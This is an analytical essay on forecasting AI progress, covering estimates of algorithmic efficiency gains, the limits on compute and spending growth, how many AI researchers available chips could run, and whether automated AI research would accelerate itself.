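One way to estimate how fast algorithms improve is to choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it, and measure how quickly the training compute they needed fell. Usually only a handful of models qualify, so the estimates can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year.

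The other method fits an equation that relates performance to compute and date across many models. This uses more data but needs more assumptions. Ho's own work used an equation of this kind and assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this is false and that the true growth could be up to nine times slower. The best companies can afford the most compute and may also have the best methods, so the equation can't easily separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods.

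Ho's collection includes studies by Ho and colleagues, by Whitfill and colleagues, and by Aaron Scher. Together with the image studies, they give a wide range:

| Estimate | Models | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image classifiers | 1.7× | |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Image classifiers | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
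| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Language models | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Language models | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher, 2025 | Language models | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | Language models, with post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Ho adds that his best guess might change from one day to the next. None of the studies fully accounts for post-training, because companies publish little about how much compute it takes. Models may also do better on tests than on real work, which would make progress look faster than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a range of twofold to sixfold.

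The price of using a model is a poor measure of how fast algorithms improve. For a fixed level of ability, prices have fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, but they also reflect cheaper hardware, companies' profit margins and the training of small models on the output of larger ones. After adjusting for hardware, one analysis of freely downloadable models found that efficiency improved 3.2-fold a year.

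### Gains that depend on scale and data

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the most important algorithmic improvements don't reduce the compute needed by the same factor for small and large models. Calculations of effective compute use a fixed multiplier for each improvement, which implies that an algorithm that halves the compute needed for a small model should also halve it for a large one.

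In one study, researchers trained small language models and removed modern features one at a time. Most features saved less than half of the compute. Multiplied together, the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement in compute efficiency over an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Measured together, the changes gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. Adding estimates from the literature for untested features still gave less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

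Gundlach and colleagues then compared networks of different sizes. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, gained on the LSTM as both got more compute. In Ho's reading of their results, it was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Continuing the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives these gains:

- 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer
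- 3.7-fold from following DeepMind's Chinchilla law, which gives models more training data for their size than an earlier rule did
- 2.6-fold from all the other changes

Together, the improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3,400. The Transformer and the Chinchilla law account for 88 per cent of that reduction, measured in orders of magnitude. Both save more compute as models grow, so much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may come from applying these two old inventions at ever larger scale.

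The measured rate also depends on the baseline architecture. Some recent Transformers use only part of the network for each token and need about half the compute of an ordinary Transformer at any size. If companies keep training larger versions, their advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold, so a forecaster could report fast progress or none from the same models.

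A serious weakness of this evidence is that the figures for 2023 extend the curves by about five orders of magnitude. The largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷. Researchers have also spent much less effort on scaling LSTMs than on scaling Transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap.

Better training data is another possible source of the gains. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for everything that compute doesn't explain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the effects of better models and better data by combining models and datasets from different years. The models ranged from GPT-2 to the much newer OLMo-2. The oldest dataset was a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens from web pages Reddit users had recommended,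 and the newest was a far larger and more carefully filtered one from 2025. Better data produced more of the improvement, though they call it naive to conclude that work on models hardly mattered.

Ho thinks both data and scale are important. Data seems the better explanation for 2025, when models improved without much growth in training compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes much less of the progress at the frontier to algorithms. It finds that compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while improvements available to all developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. It also finds that some models needed 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same ability, so an average rate of improvement may be a poor guide to the leading company's rate.

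The source of the gains matters most to a forecast if physical compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the extreme case with a model in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute. Capability is T × A, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms, until A reaches T. After that, it stays at T². If T is 1,000, research can raise capability from 1,000 to a million, but going further requires more compute. Better data might avoid this limit, at least partly. A forecaster who expects spending to level off should therefore not assume that algorithmic progress will continue at its old rate.

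### Fixed rates in an uncertain forecast

Astral Codex Ten discusses two early critics who saw that Cotra's date depended heavily on a few growth rates. The blogger Nostalgebraist called her model a wrapper for the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. If it does, companies will eventually be able to afford any amount of computing, even enough to repeat evolution. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions and that the model was still useful for calculating when the required computing would become affordable. Nostalgebraist also made a passing complaint that turned out to be more important, which was that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong parts of the model and had based her estimate of algorithmic progress on one paper.

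Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, thought the model was overconfident because Cotra had spread her probability over many possible requirements but used single values for the fall in computing prices and for algorithmic progress. With two more years of data, he also expected algorithms to improve faster than she had.

Hobbhahn's point matters because an error in a growth rate compounds every year until the forecast date. At 2.4-fold annual growth, a tenfold error in the compute requirement shifts the date by 2.6 years, while raising the growth rate from 2.4-fold to 10.7-fold makes it 19 years earlier. Because Cotra held the rates fixed, her model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

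Using the newest data does not remove the problem. The table below is based on Cotra's medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, a starting point of Grok 4 in mid-2025 and fivefold annual growth in physical compute. Only the rate of algorithmic progress varies, within Ho's 80 per cent range.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Grok 4's effective compute, in 2020 terms | Date of reaching the requirement |
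|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | Late 2031 |
| 3× | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | Early 2030 |
| 10× | 5 × 10³¹ | Early 2027 |
| 50× | 1.6 × 10³⁵ | Already passed |

The rate of progress determines both how far AI has come since 2020 and how fast it will cover the remaining distance. The highest row, 50-fold a year, is hard to believe because Grok 4 wasn't transformative. Either progress has been slower than that or the requirement is higher than the medium anchor. Ho also suspects that progress has sped up recently, in which case a tenfold rate would be too high for the early years. A forecaster should at least use a range of rates and check that each one is consistent with what AI can do today.

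### What could slow the growth

Money, chip factories and talented people can move into AI from elsewhere only once, as Shulman pointed out, so the growth of each will eventually slow. Spending on single training runs is not far from its limit. If a run costs $1 billion today and costs rise 3.5-fold a year, a run in five years will cost more than $500 billion. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's total bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

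Both companies are growing faster than the world's supply of new AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that this is possible because other companies still hold most of the world's AI compute. Suppose a company has a tenth of the total and quadruples its compute each year, while the total grows 2.5-fold. It would own all of the world's AI compute within five years, so its growth would have to slow towards that of the total well before then.

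If each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation every year, spending must rise about 1.7-fold a year to keep total computing power growing 2.5-fold. The industry's yearly capital spending is approaching $1 trillion, so at that rate it would reach about $13 trillion after five years, around a tenth of the world's present annual output. Investors might pay that if AI were earning trillions, or if they expected it to do so soon. Otherwise, lack of funding would limit growth even if factories could make the chips.

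Supply is currently the tighter limit. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. The computing power sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and is now growing 2.5-fold a year. Chips also need large amounts of fast memory, which is made on separate production lines, so building more processor factories alone won't remove the shortage.

Electric power and construction determine how quickly data centres can grow. The largest now draw almost a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. Most of the large sites that will open by 2028 are therefore already under construction or in planning, which makes the near future fairly predictable. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach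 the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

Even Hyperion may be too small to keep the largest training runs on trend. At 40 per cent of top speed, the whole site would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, whereas fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 leads to 2.8 × 10²⁸ by then. Meta could reach that figure by training for more than seven months, using number formats that let the chips work faster, or connecting several sites. Without such measures, annual growth in the compute used for single training runs would fall below fivefold before 2028.

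The number of researchers can't grow as fast as the number of chips either. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, research and engineering staff across the sector increase by about 23 per cent a year, doubling in a little over three years. The paper also cites growth of 110 per cent a year for software researchers. At that rate their number would rise 40-fold in five years, more than the supply of physicists and programmers could sustain.

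If these limits take hold before AI has taken over much of the research, progress could slow sharply. Suppose that spending stops growing, chips still improve 1.49-fold a year, and algorithmic progress falls to 1.5-fold a year because part of it depended on larger training runs. Effective compute would then grow about 2.2-fold a year, slightly less than Cotra assumed in 2020. Each remaining order of magnitude would take almost three years, compared with about ten months when physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold.

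## Converting computing power into a number of AI researchers

The chips that train a model can also run it. To estimate how many researchers they could replace, forecasters divide the available computing power by the amount one AI worker needs. Some forecasters assume an AI worker needs as many FLOP/s as a human brain, while others use the computing power needed to run an actual model. For the same chips, the two methods have given answers that differ by a factor of 70.

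### Counting brains and counting tokens

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and used roughly 44 per cent of it, or 480,000 H100 equivalents, to run models. Chips running a language model reach only about 5 to 30 per cent of their top speed, so these performed about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. If matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that is enough to match about 100,000 brains.

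The token method calculates the computing power a model needs to write tokens at a given speed. Each active parameter (one that the model uses for a given token) takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so each token requires about two FLOP per active parameter. A model with 10¹¹ active parameters that writes ten tokens a second therefore needs 2 × 10¹¹ × 10 = 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 1/500 of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Ten tokens a second is slightly faster than human thought, which Epoch AI puts at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day.

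Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day. At 240,000 tokens per worker a day, that is equivalent to 80 million workers. But a model may need more tokens than a person for the same job. On software tasks that take people an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens. Eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Combining the two approaches, Epoch AI reached a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

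The article calls the difference between 7 million and 100,000 about 500-fold, but it is 70-fold. A factor of three comes from working hours, because the token method compares a model's output over 24 hours with a person's output over eight, while 100,000 is the number of brains running at any moment. Most of the rest comes from the model being smaller than the brain. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, while the brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses.

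The token method works well for existing models and the tasks they can already do. It is a poor guide to how many AIs capable of a researcher's whole job the same chips could run, because such an AI may be much larger or need many more tokens. For an AI that nobody has built yet, the brain's computing power is a better starting point.

A forecaster should also assume the same system when estimating training compute and when estimating how many copies can run. Cotra's medium-horizon anchor describes a model that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Someone who uses that anchor to estimate when AI will arrive, but then counts copies at 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s each, underestimates the compute each copy needs by a factor of 5,000.

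### Shulman's 40 workers per chip

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Shulman estimated that each advanced chip could do the work of 40 people. He counted chips instead of FLOP/s and assumed AI about as efficient as the brain, so that one chip can run one worker. Working all 168 hours of the week accounts for a factor of about four, which leaves a factor of ten for each copy's expert skill. Shulman said factories make tens of millions of these chips each year, and at his rate 10 million of them could do the work of 400 million people.

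The number of chips was high for its time if it referred to data-centre chips. The world's stock had only just passed 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). But at recent growth rates, the industry is adding tens of millions in 2026. The factor of ten for skill is a judgement based loosely on what top engineers earn.

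Shulman also used wages to estimate how soon such a chip would pay for itself. A typical software engineer can earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and the best earn millions. A chip paid at the rate of a $2.5 million engineer, but working four times the hours, would earn $10 million a year. If it cost $30,000, it would earn back its price in about a day, and at ten times that price, in 11 days.

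These earnings could last only while such chips were rare. Ten million chips earning $10 million each would earn $100 trillion a year, as much as the world economy in Shulman's figures, so pay for this kind of work would fall long before then. But a chip that earned 1 per cent as much would still cover its price in under four months, not counting electricity and the data centre. Current models already cost less than people for tasks the models can do. Epoch AI estimated that an hour of debugging would cost $50 to $100 if a software engineer did it and $1 to $10 if GPT-5 did.

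### Why one training run leaves room for so many copies

Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token of data, and running the model takes two. Suppose a model has N parameters and trains on D tokens for T seconds. Its chips must perform 6ND/T FLOP/s. A copy that writes s tokens a second needs 2Ns FLOP/s. Dividing one by the other gives the number of copies the same chips can run:

copies = 3D / (T × s)

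If a model is trained on 10¹³ tokens over 10⁷ seconds (about four months), the chips used to train it could run 300,000 copies, each producing ten tokens a second. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate of the same size for GPT-4, with each copy producing ten words a second. It also quotes Amodei, who expects that the chips used for a training run in about 2027 could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

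The chips used to train a model can run more copies of it if it was trained on more data. The number of parameters cancels out, because a larger model takes proportionally more compute both to train and to run. Under DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law, a training run with 100 times the compute should use about ten times the data, so if it takes equally long, its chips can run about ten times as many copies.

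The number of copies is so large because models need much more data than people do to learn a job. By age 32 a person has lived for 10⁹ seconds, or 10¹⁰ tokens at ten tokens a second. If a model could learn its job from that much data, the chips that trained it in four months could run only 300 copies. Companies could still run more copies on their larger clusters, so training compute would then be a poor guide to the size of the workforce.

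The formula assumes that chips run a model as efficiently as they train it, but they usually don't. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. At each step of generating text, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips has to read 500 gigabytes of parameters from memory. One reading can serve hundreds of users at once, but the chips must also read a separate record of each user's text so far. The world's Nvidia Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could write about 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input, which is closer to how some agents work.

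Memory matters as much as FLOP/s for the size of an AI workforce. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, compared with a 2.6-fold increase in raw computing power.

### Longer thinking or a larger model

A company can run fewer copies and use the remaining compute to let each one think for longer, as DeepMind's Go programs did when they searched more deeply, or to train a larger model.

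The better choice depends on how much work the company wants done. Suppose that ten times as much thinking improves a model's results as much as ten times the training compute. The exact exchange rate varies from task to task, so this is only an illustration:

1. A model with 10¹¹ active parameters took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It uses a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, at a cost of 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.
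2. Thinking ten times as long raises the cost of each task to 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.
3. Training with ten times the compute costs an extra 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By the Chinchilla law, the new model has about three times as many parameters, so each task costs about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.
4. The larger model saves about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on each task and repays its training after about 660 million tasks.

That is about 330,000 years of full-time human work. A company that wants to replace a few thousand researchers for a year should let the smaller model think longer, while one that wants millions of workers should train the larger model. The first AI able to do a researcher's job may therefore be a model that thinks for a very long time at great expense, and the company could run far fewer copies of it than the formula gives.

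### From copies to useful researchers

Shulman expected weaker systems to come first, and it might take a thousand of them to replace one person. At that ratio, the 7 million AI workers that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI would do the work of 7,000 people. Epoch AI put the total staff of all the frontier companies at roughly 10,000, so even this reduced workforce would be close to Shulman's early marker, the point where AI adds as much as the humans do.

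Running more copies of a model can make up for the weakness of each copy only on some tasks. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time. If 101 copies vote and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, but this falls to about 2 per cent if each copy is right only 40 per cent of the time. If all the copies make the same mistakes, the majority is right no more often than a single copy.

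Where using more agents does help, the cost of doing so is falling quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price of a given level of performance on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If research work follows the same trend, in a little under three years 1,000 agents as capable as today's would cost as much to run as one does now.

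Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. If two teams do the same research, the second team's result adds almost nothing. Economists often represent the declining value of extra researchers by raising their number to a power below one. With a power of 0.5, 100 times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, but with a power of 0.2, only about 2.5 times as fast.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this formula still overstates how fast research can go, because it allows progress at any speed if there are enough researchers. He gives the example of engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. The available tools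 limit how many researchers can do useful work at once. Better tools, such as the software Anthropic has developed to coordinate teams of agents, raise that limit.

AI researchers have some advantages over people here, because new copies start with everything the model knows and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this could raise the limit a great deal, but only once, when AI takes over from humans. After that, the limit has to keep rising as fast as the workforce grows, or each additional copy will contribute less than the last.

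The similarity of the copies, however, reduces how much each additional copy contributes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr. He calls this lack of variety a severe limitation of current AI, but expects companies will eventually be able to make teams of AI more varied than teams of people.

Faster copies would reduce the duplication, because an agent that works 50 times as fast as a person knows what it has already tried. The AI Futures Project's 2025 *Compute Forecast*, written for its AI 2027 scenario, projects that one company will run a million copies at that speed on 6 per cent of its compute. Speed doesn't help when an agent has to wait for an experiment to finish.

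Nobody has measured the penalty for parallel work in AI research. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. The results would show at what group size extra agents begin to repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools let groups grow larger before that happens.

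Good judgement about which experiments to run may be scarcer than labour. A company can't try everything. Even if each parameter had only two possible values, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions. If 1,000 people at a company choose the experiments and each can direct 100 agents, the company can use only 100,000 agents, even if its chips could run more.

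AI companies are already relaxing this limit. GovAI cites Anthropic's report that in August 2026 AI did 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Each person can supervise more agents when each agent needs fewer instructions, but people still set the direction.

### The count at the end of 2026

The newest estimate of the AI workforce starts from memory chips, whose supply limits how many AI chips factories can make. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many Nvidia GB300 chips that memory could supply, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. An agent here is one continuous session of a model such as those behind Claude Code. Epoch AI puts the result at 33 to 171 million frontier agents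 running at once. Without breaks, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. If the same chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the agents could work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

These totals count hours without adjusting for the speed or quality of the work. They also include all the world's new AI chips, most of which won't be used for AI research. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of global AI compute in 2025. An AI company may also have limited access to its parent company's chips. Google DeepMind, for example, can't use the large share of computing power that Google rents out or uses elsewhere in the business, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains.

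Research agents must also compete with customers for chips. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the number of tokens Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, much faster than the capacity to produce them. Li and Bye are less certain that demand will keep up with capacity. At current prices, selling a fifth of the capacity they project would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, while the leading developers' revenue is on course for about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If demand falls short, companies will have more chips to spare for research.

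A rough count for one leading company at the end of 2026 goes like this:

1. The world had about 15 million H100 equivalents at the start of the year. At the 3.3-fold annual growth reported by Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, it has about 50 million at the end.
2. Suppose the company has a tenth of these and gives a fifth of its share to research agents. That leaves 1 million H100 equivalents.
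3. For the brain method, use the speed that OpenAI's chips reached in Epoch AI's estimate, about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each. That is a quarter of a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Running all week, it supplies the hours of about one full-time worker.
4. For current models, divide Li and Bye's totals by the world's chips at the end of 2027, about 160 million H100 equivalents on the same trend. That gives one to four workers each with frontier models and about 50 with DeepSeek's.

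| Basis | Full-time workers per H100 equivalent | Workers on 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Brain at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1 | 1 million |
| Frontier models in 2026 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 50 million |
| Brain at 10¹³ FLOP/s | 100 | 100 million |

With frontier models, the token method now gives a result close to the middle brain-based estimate, probably by coincidence. An agent that handles long texts and writes faster than a person thinks uses far more of a chip's computing power than a model producing ten tokens a second.

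The estimate depends much more on the agents' skill than on the exact number of chips. If each agent were as good as a human researcher, 1 to 4 million agents would be equivalent to 100 to 400 times the roughly 10,000 staff of the frontier companies. If research speed grows with the square root of the number of researchers working in parallel, that would speed up research 10- to 20-fold, provided the agents had enough chips for their experiments. But if it takes 1,000 agents to replace one researcher, the same chips supply the equivalent of only 1,000 to 4,000 researchers, fewer than the companies already employ.

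## Calculating whether automated research would speed itself up

If automated researchers make AI software more efficient, the same chips can run more of them, and the larger workforce can improve the software again. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* rejects this inference because research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. For example, AI companies could remove duplicated text from their training data only once, and then had to find other improvements. Forecasters therefore compare how fast the AI workforce would grow with how fast the research would get harder.

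### The growth equation

Most of these calculations use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In its simplest form, progress equals research effort divided by difficulty:

g = R / A^b

A is the level of the technology, and g is its growth rate, such as 5 per cent a month. R is research effort, or roughly the number of researchers. A^b is the difficulty of further progress, which rises with every advance. If b is 0.5, doubling A makes further progress about 1.4 times as hard, so a company needs 1.4 times as many researchers to keep g constant. If b is 2, it needs four times as many.

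Forecasters can infer b from past growth, since nobody can observe it directly. When a technology improves at a steady rate, research effort must be growing as fast as the difficulty of improving it further. The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of effort, and r equals 1/b. A technology that doubles every year while its research staff doubles every two years has an r of 2.

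Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of software efficiency lets those chips run twice as many researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. In units where R equals A, the equation becomes:

g = A / A^b = A^(1 − 1/r)

Each doubling of the software also doubles the workforce. If the next doubling takes less than twice as much work, r is greater than one and progress accelerates. If it takes exactly twice as much, r is one and progress continues at a steady rate. If it takes more than twice as much, r is below one and each doubling takes longer than the last.

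### Shulman's figures for chips and software

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Shulman started with chips because they have a long record. He took his data from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Over the period they studied, the computation a dollar buys rose a million-fold, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold.

1. A million-fold gain is about 20 doublings.
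2. An 18-fold increase in effort is about 4.2 doublings.
3. Dividing 20 by 4.2 gives an r of about 4.8.
4. Each doubling of performance therefore required about 16 per cent more effort than the one before.

Shulman argued that progress could continue despite the 18-fold increase if AI did the research. A million times as much computing could run a million times as many workers, far more than the 18 times as many that the industry needed. Some people instead take the increase as a sign that progress must eventually end. Shulman also thought r for chips had fallen somewhat as manufacturers approached physical limits, though less than one might expect, because research effort was also growing more slowly.

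For software, Shulman estimated that each doubling takes 25 to 35 per cent more effort than the last, which means an r between 2.3 and 3.1. With a middle value of 30 per cent and his starting point of eight months, the calculation goes like this:

1. The first doubling takes 8 months and doubles the AI workforce.
2. The second takes 1.3 times the effort, but twice as many workers share it. It takes 8 × 1.3 / 2 = 5.2 months.
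3. Each later doubling takes 65 per cent as long as the one before, so the next three take 3.4, 2.2 and 1.4 months.
4. The whole infinite series adds up to 8 / (1 − 0.65), or about 23 months.

The result depends heavily on the added effort. In this table, the first doubling always takes eight months and AI does all the research. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient.

| Added effort per doubling | r | Second doubling | Ten doublings |
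|---|---|---|---|
| 16% (Bloom's data for chips) | 4.8 | 4.6 months | 19 months |
| 30% | 2.6 | 5.2 months | 23 months |
| 60% | 1.5 | 6.4 months | 36 months |
| 90% | 1.1 | 7.6 months | 64 months |
| 100% | 1 | 8 months | 80 months |
| 150% | 0.8 | 10 months | 22 years |

If each doubling takes 100 per cent more effort than the last, the extra workers offset the extra difficulty and progress stays at a steady pace. At 150 per cent, progress slows, and the tenth doubling alone takes five years. At 90 per cent, progress speeds up only slowly, and ten doublings take 64 months, compared with 80 at a steady pace. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether r is above one and by how much.

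The calculation also assumes that AI does all the research from the beginning. If AI contributes half of the research effort and people the other half, doubling the AI workforce raises the total by only 50 per cent, and the second doubling takes 6.9 months instead of 5.2. If AI contributes a tenth, the second doubling takes 9.5 months, longer than the first. When the second doubling needs 30 per cent more effort than the first, progress accelerates only if AI contributes more than 30 per cent of the total.

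Duplicated work slows the acceleration further. An r estimated from past growth already accounts for duplication, because it compares the actual number of researchers with their actual results, so the threshold stays at one. But if the pace of research rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, the second doubling takes 6.5 months and the whole series of doublings takes 41 months instead of 23.

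An infinite number of doublings in 23 months is impossible in practice, because the software would reach the limits of the hardware first. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) adds in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the time needed for each cycle of the feedback loop rapidly shrinks to zero.

Ord's condition rules out the infinity but can still allow very fast progress. If no doubling can take less than a month, Shulman's ten doublings take 25 months instead of 23, and the software then continues to double every month. If the minimum is six months, they take 62 months, and most of the acceleration disappears.

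### Estimates of r for AI software

Shulman mentioned early work by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* The paper applied Bloom's method to AI, estimating research effort from papers, citations and employment. As Shulman recalled, the number of researchers took several years to double, while algorithmic efficiency doubled in less than a year. If the workforce doubled every three years and efficiency every eight months, r would be 4.5.

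Later estimates are mostly lower. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI compares five of them with his own. In a Forethought report of March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assumed that AI had fully taken over AI research. They divided the rate of progress in several areas of software by the growth of research inputs and got a range of 1 to 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden used data on image recognition in a second Forethought report that year, on how fast and how large an intelligence explosion would be. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs in 2024, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied both language models and image recognition in 2025.

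| Estimate | Software | Central r | Range | Ten doublings at the central r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas | None given | 1 to 4 | 20 to 80 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 50 months |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 14 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 28 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 46 months |
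| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 66 months |

The last column applies the same arithmetic as before, with an eight-month first doubling. For Eth and Davidson, it covers their whole range.

Most of the central estimates of r are above one, but four of the six ranges include values below it. Davidson and Houlden's range supports opposite forecasts. Ten doublings take 20 months if r is 3.6, but if r is 0.4, the second doubling takes almost two years and the third more than five.

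The size of an explosion also depends on how much software can improve. At Davidson and Houlden's central value of 1.2, the first ten doublings take 50 months and the next ten take 16. If software reaches its limits after a thousandfold improvement, which is about ten doublings, the faster second ten never happen.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement is about what to count as research effort. Tadepalli's central estimate is that AI software becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year. He divides this growth rate by that of staff at leading AI companies, which has been about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, and gets an r of 1.07. Using the 23 per cent annual growth in research and engineering staff across the whole sector would instead give an r of 4.4. If the computing power used for experiments is also counted, effort grows about 3.2-fold a year and r falls to 0.8.

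Each choice is open to doubt. Companies' staff numbers include many people who do no research, so they may overstate the growth in research effort. The whole sector includes many researchers who contribute little to the most advanced models. Whether to count experiments depends on how well extra labour can replace them. Two versions of the model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gave conflicting answers to that question.

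Tadepalli's staff figures also cover a different period, running from late 2022, while his main efficiency figures cover April 2024 to November 2025. Dividing one rate by the other gives the true r only if progress was steady. If companies hired so fast that progress was still speeding up in response, the ratio is too low.

The rate of progress is just as uncertain as the growth in effort. Tadepalli combined four measurements of how fast the compute needed for a fixed result falls. Used alone, each would give a different r:

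| Measurement | Efficiency gain per year | Weight | r if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models, adjusted for hardware | 3.2× | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute to train language models | 2.7× | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute to train image classifiers | 2.5× | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1× | 1/6 | 0.1 |

He gave the most weight to the compute needed to run models because that determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. But this measurement covers only a few models over a short period, and its 90 per cent interval runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year.

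The lowest measurement leaves out the gains that Gundlach and colleagues traced to methods that work better in larger models. If those gains would stop on a fixed stock of chips, r would be far below one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a reason they might continue. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because their companies kept making those runs larger. If computing power stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that don't depend on that growth, though past data can't show how much they would find.

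### Separating capability from efficiency

The simple equation also implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If the equation were right, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

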